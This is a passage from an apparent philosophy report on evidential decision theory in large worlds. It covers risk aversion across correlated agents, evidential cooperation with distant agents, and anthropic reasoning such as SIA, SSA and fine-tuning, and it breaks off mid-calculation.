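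The table shows how many lives, saved for certain, she would consider as good as $n$ spins. The larger values come from a normal approximation, in which the total number of lives saved follows a bell curve.

| People choosing | Sure rescues save | Spins save on average | Worth to her with $u(v)=\sqrt{v}$ | Worth to her with $r(p)=p^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,027 | 1,018 | 917 |
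| 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,541 | 20,531 | 20,049 |

With the square-root function, she deducts a little over nine lives for risk whether there are a thousand spins or a million. The average advantage of the wheels grows by one life for every 37 spins, so it exceeds the deduction after roughly 350 spins. With $r(p)=p^2$, the deduction grows to about $3.5\sqrt{n}$ lives for $n$ spins, and the advantage of the wheels exceeds it only after about 16,500 spins.

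Wilkinson's 2022 draft says that 1,000 repetitions are enough for both theories, which is correct for the square root but not for $r(p)=p^2$. PhilArchive listed no later version of the paper in January 2026. *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, a companion paper by Wilkinson, contains a similar error. It compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a one-in-100 chance of curing 101, and gives 11 repetitions as the threshold for $r(p)=p^2$. But the worse of two runs of 11 gambles cures only about 1.1 people on average, against 11 for certain, and the true threshold is around 320,000. The paper's threshold of about 2,540 for the square root does agree with the normal approximation.

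These corrections don't damage the argument if the doctor has anything like $10^{16}$ correlated counterparts. Weak correlation doesn't damage it either, as long as there are enough people and those anti-correlated with her are in the minority.

The companion paper concludes that caution about risk can persist over a lifetime of decisions, partly because some of the most important decisions come only once. One of its examples is Norman Borlaug's decision to research new breeds of wheat. Under EDT, this reason for caution no longer holds, because in a large enough world a great many people face such a once-in-a-lifetime decision, and each person's choice is evidence about what the others choose.

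### Why very many may not be enough

Some cautious people would prefer the sure rescues for any finite number of wheels. Suppose the doctor's utility function is $u(v)=1-2^{-v}$, so each life saved halves the distance to a ceiling of 1. After $n$ sure rescues, the remaining distance is $0.5^n$. After $n$ spins, it is on average about $(36/37)^n$, or $0.973^n$, which is always larger. This function has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the doctor's willingness to take a bet doesn't depend on how many lives she has already saved. If she refuses the bet once, she also refuses any number of independent repetitions.

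Buchak's theory has a similar exception if $r$ jumps at certainty. Suppose $r(p) = p/2$ for $p < 1$, and $r(1) = 1$. Then $n$ spins are worth half the average number of lives they save, or about $0.51n$ lives, so she never gives up $n$ sure rescues for them.

Caution also survives if the options have equal expected value. Wilkinson opens his paper with a wheel that saves 37 people, not 38, and so saves exactly one person on average. He asks readers to consider the appeal of the sure rescue. Even the smallest deduction for risk makes the wheel worse than the sure rescue at every finite $n$, so the finite argument does not apply to the case that first makes caution attractive.

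Infinitely many correlated agents would remove most of these exceptions. Wilkinson warns that a result that holds in the limit may not hold at infinity. If you keep doubling the width of a square metre and halving its height, its area is one square metre at every step, but at infinity only a line remains, which has no area. He therefore compares the infinite outcomes directly, using a rule called Expansionism, which sums the differences between them over ever larger regions.

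After a million pairs of choices, spinning the wheels saves about 27,000 more lives on average than the sure rescues, with a standard deviation of about 6,200. After a hundred million, the average lead is 2.7 million and the standard deviation about 62,000. By the strong law of large numbers, the lead eventually becomes positive and stays positive with probability 1. Spinning is then almost certain to produce the better world. Even the most cautious theory should rank a certain outcome above a worse certain outcome, so her attitude to risk no longer matters.

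With 37 people on the wheel, the running difference never stops crossing zero, so Expansionism ranks neither outcome above the other. Wilkinson calls this result weaker than risk neutrality but consistent with it.

### If the number of people is uncertain

Nobody knows whether infinitely many people face the doctor's choice. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that infinitely many do and a 50% chance that only a hundred do. If only a hundred do, the sure rescues may turn out better, but by at most a hundred lives. If infinitely many do, there is no limit to how many more lives the wheels save. Wilkinson argues that an even chance of an infinite gain should outweigh the possible finite loss, except for someone with a very extreme attitude to risk.

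For example, a doctor might value saving $v$ lives at $u(v)=1-2^{-v}$. Saving one life then provides half the upper limit of utility, so she would rather save one person for certain than take a 49 percent chance of saving everyone on Earth.

A much gentler ceiling would keep her cautious, though. With $u(v)=1-e^{-v/500}$ she still prefers the sure rescues to the wheels at every finite $n$, but she prefers one sure life to a chance of saving unlimited numbers only when that chance is below about one in 500. In an infinite world both choices save infinitely many people, so both have the maximum utility and her choice depends only on the finite possibilities. A real drawback is that she must be indifferent between two infinite outcomes even though one is better by Wilkinson's rule, but this isn't obviously an extreme attitude to risk.

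Wilkinson also says that a probability of 0.01 or even 0.001 that there are infinitely many such people would suffice. This is harder to accept, since $r$ might be zero for some small positive probabilities, a suggestion he cites from Buchak. Ignoring a one-in-a-thousand chance of an infinite gain in that way would be less bizarre than ignoring an even chance of one.

### When everyone's gamble fails together

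Roulette wheels suit the argument because their results are independent of one another, unlike the results of the same treatment used in different places. Wilkinson considers a choice between saving one life for certain and taking an even chance of saving three or none, where success in one place suggests that the same strategy would succeed elsewhere.

If the results are independent, two people choosing together are enough to make the gamble better than the sure rescues with the square-root function, and three are enough with $r(p)=p^2$. But if the gamble either works for everyone or fails for everyone, $n$ people save $3n$ lives or none. With $r(p)=p^2$, that is worth $0.75n$ lives, less than the $n$ lives they could save for sure. With the square-root function, its expected utility is about $0.87\sqrt{n}$, compared with $\sqrt{n}$ for the sure rescues. She therefore still prefers the sure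 rescues, however many people there are.

Wilkinson replies with a theorem that Sergei Bernstein published in 1927. The average of dependent results still converges on the expected value if their variance is bounded and the covariance between any two results shrinks to zero as they get further apart in the sequence. He thinks real decisions meet the second condition, because results are less informative about one another the further apart the people involved are in space and time.

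The covariance between patients' results may plausibly fade with distance when the results depend on luck, but not when they depend on an unknown fact that holds everywhere. A doctor may not know whether a molecule relieves pain in bodies like her patient's, but duplicates of her patient a googol metres away will respond to it in the same way, and an infinite world contains infinitely many of them.

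Suppose a new drug saves three lives per dose when it works. The doctor thinks it equally likely that it works 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time, and the true rate is the same everywhere. With enough doctors, the drug saves either 2.7 or 0.3 lives per doctor, against 1 for the old treatment. Its expected value is 1.5, but neither choice is certain to turn out better. With $r(p)=p^2$ the new drug is worth

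$$0.3+(2.7-0.3)\times 0.5^2=0.9$$

lives per doctor, so she stays with the old treatment. More doctors remove the luck of individual doses but not the shared uncertainty about the drug, and for an evidentialist this uncertainty now affects all of their patients at once. Wilkinson's conclusion is therefore much stronger for roulette wheels than for decisions that depend on unknown science.

### Dread of the worst suffering

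Suppose a doctor mainly fears that her patient will suffer terribly. One treatment causes an hour of pain for certain. Another normally causes none, but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 100,000 hours of pain (more than eleven years). The expected pain is 1 hour for the first and 0.1 hours for the second. Suppose also that she is so cautious that she judges each treatment by the worst of twenty independent runs, so that $r(p)=p^{20}$. For a single patient, the risky treatment then counts as 2 hours of pain, so she chooses the treatment that causes one hour for certain.

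Suppose 100,000 doctors make correlated choices, but their patients' results are independent. The sure treatment then causes a total of 100,000 hours of suffering, while the worst of twenty runs of the risky treatment causes about 96,000 hours on average. The doctor should now choose the risky treatment, and the case for it gets stronger as the number of doctors grows. In an infinite world, if the doctors choose the risky treatment, about one patient in a million will suffer for eleven years.

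She may still find this unacceptable, but if so, she is objecting that eleven years of pain for one person are worse than an hour each for a million people, which is a judgment about the value of outcomes rather than about risk. She can account for this by giving prolonged agony more weight. If each hour of it counts as 20 ordinary hours, the risky treatment's expected harm equals 2 ordinary hours of pain, and she should avoid it however many doctors there are. Wilkinson's argument allows this because it assumes only that value adds up across people and places, and he includes views that give priority to the worse off.

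So his argument is a problem for someone who counts hours of pain equally and relies on risk aversion to rule out rare disasters. She can still be cautious about uncertainty that doesn't average out, such as whether a whole class of animals can feel pain. The argument isn't a problem for someone who gives extreme suffering extra weight for its own sake.

### What to give up

Wilkinson leaves readers to decide how to respond to his result. Committed evidentialists can stop being risk-averse. Readers who find risk neutrality absurd can treat the argument as a reason to reject EDT, and those who want to keep both EDT and caution can give up equal concern for distant events. They could also deny that their choices are evidence about other agents, as the tickle defence suggests, but Wilkinson thinks this would need a better argument than evidentialists have offered.

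The doctor's caution may disappear even if she rejects EDT. In his companion paper, Wilkinson notes that enough background uncertainty can push any plausible theory toward the option with the higher expected value. Suppose the doctor follows CDT and about 4,100 other people will spin wheels whatever she does. If she applies $r(p)=p^2$ to the total number of lives saved, one more wheel adds so little to the overall risk that she should spin hers too. To remain cautious, she has to care about the difference she herself makes, not only about how the world turns out.

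She could also accept that spinning the wheel is better but deny that she ought to do it. Wilkinson's argument is about which option is better, and he allows that special relationships or moral constraints can affect what someone ought to do. This might preserve a doctor's duty to her patient, but it helps less when she is choosing between strangers to whom she has no special duty.

Caring less about distant people would make her cautious again only if she discounted them very steeply. Suppose enormous numbers of them are certain to choose as she does, and each counts for a tiny fraction of a person nearby. Their luck averages out, so the wheels give them a small but practically certain gain. With the square-root function, she still chooses the sure rescue only if all these distant people together count for less than about a dozen people nearby. With $r(p)=p^2$, the limit is about 36.

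## Whether to act on the values of distant agents

In the examples so far, the distant people whose choices resemble the doctor's mostly want what she wants, or the opposite. But many agents who reason like her presumably want something else, such as beauty or knowledge. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to promote such agents' values because doing so is evidence that they promote one's own. If ECL is right, someone who only wants to reduce suffering may have reason to promote things she doesn't care about.

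### From a near-copy to strangers

Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay one dollar to give the other three dollars. They can't communicate, and each cares only about their own money. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever Bob does, Alice is a dollar better off refusing, and the same is true for Bob, yet both would be better off if both paid than if neither did. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden supposes that Alice's paying makes it 50 percentage points more likely that Bob pays, as it might if he were a near-copy of her. On EDT, her expected gain from paying is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 dollars, and it is positive whenever the increase in probability exceeds one third.

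Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), starts from a 20-player game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Each player can either add two dollars to everyone else's payoff or keep five dollars. Players get 38 dollars each if everyone cooperates, but only five if nobody does. Hofstadter tells the players that he chose them because they think alike about strange problems. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), cooperating is the better choice if it raises the probability that each of the 19 others cooperates by just over 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

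Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. It matters more in a large world, where the doctor knows almost nothing about the others except that some of them think as she does. She can't send them money, but she can benefit anyone who cares about what happens in places they'll never see. If a distant art lover wants there to be more beauty anywhere, a mural in the doctor's hospital partly satisfies that wish. The doctor can't help a distant person who only wants ice cream for himself.

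In Oesterheld's main example, someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering lives in a world where little of it is left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help create a happy society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with broader values. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world that is full of interesting things but also contains wars, loneliness and blood sports. The art lover could relieve a great deal of misery there with little loss to art. If the two think alike, the suffering reducer's choice to help agents with other values is evidence that the art lover will do the same. The art lover would then relieve far more misery than the suffering reducer neglected. Oesterheld stipulates these numbers and admits that comparing utility between agents is difficult.

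Exact copies of the doctor are no use as trading partners, because they already want what she wants. ECL requires agents who decide as she does but have different goals. The agents she helps don't have to be the ones who help her. Suppose Alice's choices are evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, suggests that Alice should help Charlie. If everyone helps the person whose choices are evidence about their own, Charlie helps Bob and Bob helps Alice. When Alice follows this rule, that is evidence that Bob follows it too and so helps her.

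### How similar the others have to be

In an invented example, there are two kinds of agent, relief-seekers like the doctor and art lovers, with $N$ of each. Every agent can produce 10 units of what she values, or 7 units of that and 7 units of what the other kind values. All the relief-seekers are certain to choose as the doctor does. Let $c$ be the amount by which her cooperating raises the probability that each art lover cooperates. Her cooperating is evidence that $N$ relief-seekers each give up 3 units of relief and that $cN$ more art lovers each provide 7, so the expected change in relief is

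$$N(7c-3).$$

The doctor's cooperation is evidence of more relief overall only if $c$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percentage points. If the correlation is perfect ($c = 1$), relief rises from $10N$ to $14N$ units. If $c$ is 0.3, cooperation is evidence of $0.9N$ fewer units of relief.

The size of the world doesn't affect this threshold. In MacAskill and colleagues' wager, a tiny correlation was enough because many people shared it. Here, a larger population of art lovers comes with a larger population of relief-seekers, whose total sacrifice grows at the same rate.

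The threshold of 3/7 assumes perfect correlation among relief-seekers. If the doctor's choice shifts the other relief-seekers by only 20 percentage points and the art lovers by 10, the cost falls to 0.6 units per pair and the gain to 0.7, so cooperation pays again. Only the ratio of the two correlations matters. Finnveden's condition for a deal between two kinds of agent, $A$ and $B$, amounts to

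$$\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{BA}}{c_{AA}\,c_{BB}}\times\frac{g_A\,g_B}{l_A\,l_B}>1.$$

Here $c_{AB}$ is how much one $A$'s cooperation changes the probability that each $B$ cooperates, and $c_{AA}$ is how much it changes that probability for each other $A$. Each $A$ loses $l_A$ by cooperating, and each cooperating $B$ contributes $g_A$ to the $A$s' values. The condition assumes that at least one side can scale its contribution up or down.

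Finnveden illustrates this with Alice, who values only paperclips, and Bob, who values only staples. Alice can make a paperclip for six dollars or a staple for one, while Bob pays six dollars for either. If they are the only two agents and each one's choice shifts the other's by 10 percentage points, the product of influence and leverage is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, and no deal is possible. If the universe contains vast numbers of each kind of agent, and each choice shifts those of the same kind by 20 points and those of the other kind by 10, the product is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and a deal is possible. Alice's own sacrifice is still certain, but in a large world it is a negligible part of the total cost.

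The number of agents of each kind affects the terms of the deal, though not Finnveden's condition. Suppose art lovers outnumber relief-seekers two to one and the terms stay at 7 and 7. Relief-seekers then gain if the correlation $c$ exceeds 3/14, but art lovers gain only if it exceeds 6/7. At a correlation of 0.5, the art lovers would refuse, and the doctor would have to offer them better terms. People whose only aim is less suffering may well be a minority, so they could usually have to do the same.

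### Uncertain values and an unmade bargain

The doctor doesn't know what distant agents value or how many would cooperate. Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, assigns each agent a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. An agent of type $t$ has a probability $p(t'\mid t)$ that any other agent is of type $t'$. In a very large population, what she produces for herself is negligible, so a compromise benefits her type if

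$$\sum_{t'\neq t}p(t'\mid t)\,G_{t'}\ \ge\ p(t\mid t)\,L,$$

where $L$ is what an agent of her own type gives up and $G_{t'}$ is what an agent of type $t'$ adds to her values. In the invented example, the doctor breaks even if she thinks that 30 percent of the others are art lovers and 70 percent are relief-seekers, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. The ratio is 3/7 again. Treutlein argues that doubts about whether others reason similarly can go into the same probabilities, so a common but weakly correlated type counts like a rare one.

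These doubts can reduce the gains quickly. Suppose each agent divides a fixed budget between relief and art, and each has square-root returns, so the first dollars achieve the most. If the two types are equally common, each agent should give half the budget to the other type's values and gains 41 percent. If the doctor and the art lovers each think only one agent in ten is of the other type, each should give away about 1.2 percent of the budget and gains about 0.6 percent. Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease", because each agent expects fewer partners and also gets less from each. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains shrink more slowly.

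The model doesn't determine what the compromise should be. Treutlein shows that an efficient compromise requires all cooperators to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, but agents who can't talk to one another have to guess the weights. Oesterheld proposes putting everyone's utility functions on a common scale and adding them up. Treutlein objects that some ways of doing this can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had compromised. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. But agents in ECL never bargain, so it is unclear what "without an agreement" means.

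Treutlein also proves that any outcome every agent prefers to ordinary non-cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that some pattern of beliefs about correlations would make each agent's part in it her best choice. This doesn't show that anyone ought to have those beliefs. He leaves the case where agents start from different prior probabilities for future work, and he assumes that value adds up across universes, which rules out the average view.

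Some agents may also do better by leaving others out. Finnveden describes a game in which two people can each press a button that gives the other person $3 and costs the presser and a third person $1 each. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third person loses $2. The third person can press a button that costs her $1 and gives the others $1 each. If all three press, their combined gain is $3, so however it is divided, the first two can't each get at least $2 unless the third loses money.

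Suffering reducers could easily be in the third person's position. Lovers of art and lovers of knowledge might agree to fill planets with gifted, restless creatures, some of whom would be miserable. The suffering reducer would prefer that nobody cooperated, but her refusal may not be evidence that the other two will refuse. Finnveden suggests that the third person might help anyway, hoping for a transfer that reduces her loss from 2 dollars to 1.50, though he isn't sure this hope would be reasonable. So ECL among other agents might be bad for a suffering reducer's goals even if joining in is her best response.

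### Whether shared reasoning comes with shared values

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide action for humans and early AI systems, and probably even for advanced superintelligences. His critique is dated December 2025, though he has said he wrote it "a while back". He suggests that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, the ratio in Finnveden's condition is lower, which directly weakens the case for ECL. In the invented example, suppose the doctor's choice shifts other relief-seekers by 50 percentage points and art lovers by 10. Cooperating then loses 1.5 units per pair and gains 0.7, which is a net loss however large the world is.

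Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* explains in more detail why this might be so. Buhler wrote it in 2023 and later published it with a warning that he no longer agreed with all of it and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. He accepts that people should practise ECL in theory, but thinks it gives them no good reason to change what they do. He argues that two agents whose decisions correlate probably have genes, experiences or a mental architecture in common, and that these also influence what they value. He compares this to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, usually because they share an ancestor and less often because of convergent evolution.

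Buhler imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, and asks which opponent is more likely to decide as she does, Alice before lunch or a random believer in superrationality from elsewhere in the multiverse. Surely it is Alice before lunch, but he adds that even this correlation is fragile, since her mood, or who explains the problem to her, could change her conclusion.

The fragility matters less than Buhler suggests. If small differences in mood weaken the doctor's correlation with other relief-seekers as much as her correlation with art lovers, the ratio between the two stays the same. His argument from common origins is more damaging because it affects only the correlation with art lovers. But in a large enough world, even agents with nearly identical origins can have different values. Somewhere there is a woman with the doctor's genes and most of her upbringing who had an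 inspiring music teacher and never saw a patient in agony. She might reason about prisoner's dilemmas just as the doctor does. If most of the doctor's partners are like this, the doctor would be compromising with roughly human values, which she can learn about from the people around her. Buhler would answer that predicting such agents' values reliably would take absurdly accurate simulations. That seems too demanding a standard for a rough guess, though it is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know how common each set of values is.

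Everyday cases such as voting give little support to ECL. The voters in *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* treat their choice as evidence about people who share their views, so the correlation is between people with the same values. If a voter thought her choice was equally good evidence about her opponents, and there were as many opponents as allies, the extra votes would cancel out.

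Proponents don't seem to have published a direct reply to DiGiovanni, but *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* covers related worries. One of its answers is that weak influences add up, as they did in the wager. That doesn't answer DiGiovanni, because the losses add up too. If the doctor's choice raises each of a million art lovers' chance of cooperating by a tenth of a percentage point, about a thousand more cooperate and provide 7,000 units of relief. But if a million relief-seekers all make the same choice as her, they give up 3 million units.

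A better answer is that the agents' decisions can correlate at a more abstract level. The doctor and the art lover have different options, but both can decide to benefit the combined values of everyone who practises ECL. Finnveden similarly points out that he can argue for his own procedure for choosing a compromise without mentioning anyone's particular values or circumstances. If both agents find that argument persuasive for the same reasons, their decisions might correlate strongly despite their different goals.

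However, each of them must still consider how well the commitment would serve her own values. The doctor may hesitate because the compromise could create more beings who suffer, while the art lover has no such worry. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* also reports unpublished work arguing that differences in agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, though the paper's own guess is that these differences only reduce ECL's value.

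Buhler mentions Treutlein's 2018 argument that there may be a wager in favour of assuming that one has correlated counterparts with different values. This wager is weaker than the one for EDT, because what one gives up grows along with what one gains. If the doctor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that art lovers are perfectly correlated with her and a 99 percent chance that they aren't correlated at all, she should expect to lose 2.93 units per pair in the invented example. But a 1 percent chance would be enough to break even if she could give art lovers 100 units by giving up 1, and they could do the same for her, as in Oesterheld's example. So DiGiovanni's argument rules out trades where the gains are not much larger than the losses long before it rules out trades where they are far larger, and whether to act on distant agents' values depends heavily on how many of the latter there are.

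### What a suffering reducer would do differently

Oesterheld recommends promoting moral pluralism, moral reflection and ordinary cooperation between people who can affect one another. He also wants to make sure that our descendants, who will know more about distant agents' values, practise ECL. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* likewise suggests leaving the details to the future and favouring actions that benefit many value systems without giving up much of one's own.

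Oesterheld thinks that perhaps the most important intervention is to ensure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists ways ECL might affect present decisions, mainly by giving people reason to try to ensure that powerful AI systems practise it, whether or not those systems share human goals. Treutlein cautions that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse.

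ECL most clearly changes how someone who wants less suffering should try to persuade others. If she campaigns only for her own values, this is evidence that distant agents campaign for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out. She would do better to encourage people to reflect and to take several moral views seriously. She should also avoid blocking something that others value highly just to prevent a little suffering. On many political issues, ECL may have no clear implications. Oesterheld raises the worry that we know too little about distant agents' values to say whether ECL favours or opposes mass surveillance, legal marijuana or the death penalty. He thinks that evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about those values.

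Most of this advice is sensible even in a small world. A suffering reducer who obstructs everyone else's projects will lose allies and provoke opposition, and she may be wrong about ethics. Rival campaigns on Earth also cancel each other out. So if she already compromises with the people around her, ECL may change her behavior very little.

Proponents think the remaining difference could be large. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* reports Oesterheld's estimate, a personal judgment from a conversation, that acting on ECL is worth as much to him as multiplying the resources of people with his values by 1.5 to 5. In the square-root example, two equally common types would double each other's effective resources, but even a multiplier of 1.5 requires the other type to make up about 41 percent of the relevant agents. If it makes up only 10 percent, the multiplier is about 1.01. More types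 or faster-diminishing returns could raise these figures, while DiGiovanni's argument lowers them.

ECL differs most from ordinary cooperation when nobody nearby can return a favour. Suppose the doctor is the last trustee of a charitable fund. She must secretly spend the remaining money on either a little pain relief or preserving a magnificent cave that no one will ever visit. Ordinary cooperation gives her no reason to choose the cave, because no one will find out or repay her. Suppose the cave is worth ten times as much to art lovers as the relief is to her, and that they can relieve suffering while giving up equally little of what they value. On EDT, she should preserve the cave if her choice shifts theirs by more than a tenth as much as it shifts the choices of other relief-seekers.

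## How reasoning from one's own existence changes the odds and the stakes

So far the doctor has taken the probability of a large world from cosmologists and asked what her choices would be evidence of in one. But she also knows that she exists, which may be less surprising if there are more people like her. If her existence is evidence for a large world, it changes the odds in the earlier calculations. Under EDT, it can also lead her to count the same people twice, once when she estimates how likely a large world is and again when she estimates how many people will choose as she does.

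### Three ways to count observers

Let $w$ be a possible world, described completely except for which person in it the doctor is. Let $n(w)$ be the number of observers in $w$ whose evidence matches hers, and $N(w)$ the number in her reference class, the group she treats herself as a random member of. Each anthropic rule multiplies the prior probability of every world by some factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The factors for SIA and SSA are

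$$f_{\mathrm{SIA}}(w)=n(w),\qquad f_{\mathrm{SSA}}(w)=\frac{n(w)}{N(w)}.$$

In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021) compare these two rules with a third, which this report calls the minimal rule. Its factor is 1 if anyone in $w$ has her evidence and 0 if no one does.

Suppose the doctor starts with even odds between one universe and a million. Each universe holds ten billion observers, exactly one of whom has her evidence. On SIA, the odds become a million to one in favour of the million universes. On SSA they stay even, because one observer in ten billion has her evidence either way. They also stay even on the minimal rule.

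Now suppose her evidence is so detailed that each universe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing somebody who shares it. SIA and SSA give the same odds as before. But somebody with her evidence is almost certain to exist among a million universes, so the minimal rule favours a million universes over one by a thousand to one. If she followed that rule, she would be making the same mistake as when she described her evidence only as "a doctor in this situation went back".

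The minimal rule can lead to extravagant conclusions about the size of reality even though it doesn't count observers. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a multiverse of $10^{100}$ universes with a prior probability of one in a million. Someone then reads a 410-page book of random letters. A single universe has room for only a minuscule fraction of all possible books of that length, so this exact book is nearly $10^{100}$ times as likely to turn up somewhere in the multiverse as in just one universe. On the minimal rule, reading it raises the probability of the multiverse to 99.9...9 percent, with 94 nines. Reading a history of the Napoleonic Wars would have a similar effect.

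### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom devised the standard objection to SIA, which Armstrong (2017) retells in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. In it, physics leaves open whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physicists are about to run an experiment to find out. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them that the larger universe is almost certainly the real one, because it contains $10^{24}$ times as many observers. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe and gave wrong answers only once in a billion times, he would still think the larger one $10^{15}$ times as probable.

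SIA counts only observers who share one's evidence, so the case works only if the number of such philosophers grows with the population. Armstrong points out that if each universe contains exactly one of them, the odds stay even.

The philosopher's confidence seems absurd, since he has done no physics. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, considers an even worse version, in which someone proposes that an unimaginably large number of your copies are hidden in your closet. The proposer can always name a larger number, so it can grow faster than your credence in the proposal shrinks. SIA also breaks down if the expected number of observers is infinite.

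Carlsmith nevertheless defends SIA. He grants that the presumptuous philosopher case is a bad result for SIA but suggests that it may be worth accepting for the sake of a simple theory, much as some philosophers accept that enough barely happy lives would be better than fewer excellent ones. He also argues that the result follows from reasoning people find compelling in smaller cases.

The best known of these is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they also erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she has to say how probable it is that the coin landed heads. Under SIA, the answer is one third, because two of her three possible awakenings follow tails.

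Carlsmith cites an argument by Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius for the same answer. If the researchers woke her on both days however the coin landed, she would have four possibilities to consider, each with probability 1/4. If they then told her that the coin hadn't landed heads with today being Tuesday, three equal possibilities would remain, so heads would have probability 1/3. In the original case she knows this without being told. A defender of SSA can reply that ruling out an awakening she might have had is different from knowing that there was never going to be one. But anyone who accepts the argument for two awakenings will find it hard to explain why it fails for $10^{24}$ awakenings.

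SSA also has presumptuous consequences. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity in the year 2200, and a vast future population if humanity survives. Suppose that population would make the total number of people a billion times larger. On SSA, someone alive today is then a billion times more likely to find herself this early in history if the device goes off than if it doesn't. The odds therefore shift from a million to one against destruction to a thousand to one in favour. This version of the Doomsday argument applies Lazy Adam's reasoning to a possible catastrophe.

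*SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* describes a case in which archaeologists find overwhelming evidence that quintillions of Neanderthals once lived. If Neanderthals belong to the reference class, a follower of SSA should reject the evidence, because had that many Neanderthals lived, she would very probably have been one of them. She could exclude Neanderthals from the class, but it is hard to find a principled place to draw the line.

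These arguments make the philosopher's presumption a poor reason to prefer SSA, but they don't prove that SIA is right, and Carlsmith allows that a better theory may exist. If SIA is right, someone who wants less suffering should expect there to be far more of it than astronomy alone suggests, though most of it still cancels out when she compares her options.

### Whether life in this universe is evidence for others

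The small cosmological constant is one example of fine-tuning, the apparent fact that only a narrow range of physical constants permits life. Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that treating fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse is a fallacy. He compared this to the reasoning of a gambler who sees a double six and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that night. Earlier rolls don't make a double six any likelier on this one. Roger White argued similarly in 2000 that other universes don't make *this* universe any likelier to support life.

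Isaacs and colleagues agree with White that people shouldn't replace what they know about this universe with the weaker fact that some universe has life, but they deny that this makes the number of universes irrelevant. If every universe had a number stamped on the outside, where its inhabitants couldn't see it, the chance that Universe One has life would be the same however many others there were. But an inhabitant wouldn't know whether he was in Universe One, so he couldn't use that chance as the prior probability that his own universe has life.

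They then test the three rules on a small model. The prior probability is two thirds that there is one universe and one third that there are four. Each universe is a room that is equally likely to be any of four colours, and you find yourself in a black one. In the first version, every room has an occupant. In the second, which represents fine-tuning, each room has a one-in-ten chance of being occupied. The table shows how many times larger the odds on four universes become.

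| Rule | Every room has an occupant | One-in-ten chance of an occupant |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| SSA | 1 | 3.4 |
| Minimal rule | 2.7 | 3.8 |

With fine-tuning, all three rules raise the probability of four universes from 33 percent to between 63 and 67 percent. If life has probability $p$ in each universe and there are $n$ universes in the multiverse, the factor on SSA is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}.$$

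The numerator is the chance that at least one universe has life, and the denominator is the chance that a single universe does. On SIA the factor is always $n$, so one's own existence supports the multiverse, but fine-tuning adds no further support. White noticed that fine-tuning can't strengthen this kind of argument, but he also thought fine-tuning would weaken it. Isaacs and colleagues show that it doesn't, because rarer life reduces the expected number of observers by the same proportion on both hypotheses.

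They also prove that any rule meeting certain conditions favours $n$ universes over one whenever $n$ is less than $1/p$. The conditions are roughly that universes are independent and have the same chances, that a person's evidence depends only on what is in her own universe, that only evidence can change the relative probabilities of worlds, and that she is certain somebody exists.

The proof is easiest to follow when comparing two universes with one, where each universe has probability $p=1/10$ of containing life. The chance that exactly one universe has life is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if there are two, and 0.10 if there is one. If exactly one has life, her evidence doesn't bear on whether there is also an empty one. If there is only one universe, she knows that it has life. Her evidence must therefore multiply the odds on two universes by at least 1.8, whatever rule she uses.

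A second theorem covers multiverses of any size, but it also assumes that a person's evidence wouldn't favour a single universe if every universe had life. Isaacs and colleagues don't think this always holds. On SSA, for example, people who found their universe surprisingly empty might have some evidence that it was the only one.

The theorems answer Hacking and White in the simple setting that both sides assume, but the universes in current physical theories aren't fully independent. The theorems also don't set the prior probability of a multiverse, so someone who starts out thinking a multiverse extremely unlikely can accept that life is evidence for it and still think it unlikely.

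### Ten people and one bet

Anthropic reasoning raises more problems when people act on it. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads or ten if it lands tails, each in an identical sealed room. Each person can accept or refuse a bet on behalf of a charity. For every acceptance, the charity gains 1 dollar if the coin landed tails and loses $x$ dollars if it landed heads. The people all reason alike, and each is certain the others will choose as she does.

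An ex ante policy is the plan that looks best before anyone learns who or where she is. A planner choosing for everybody before the toss would see equal chances of gaining 10 dollars and losing $x$ dollars, so she would tell them to accept the bet if $x$ is at most 10.

A person who wakes up in one of the rooms and follows SIA has a credence of 10/11 in tails. If she also follows EDT, she counts the acceptances of all ten people, since her own is evidence of theirs. Her expected gain for the charity is

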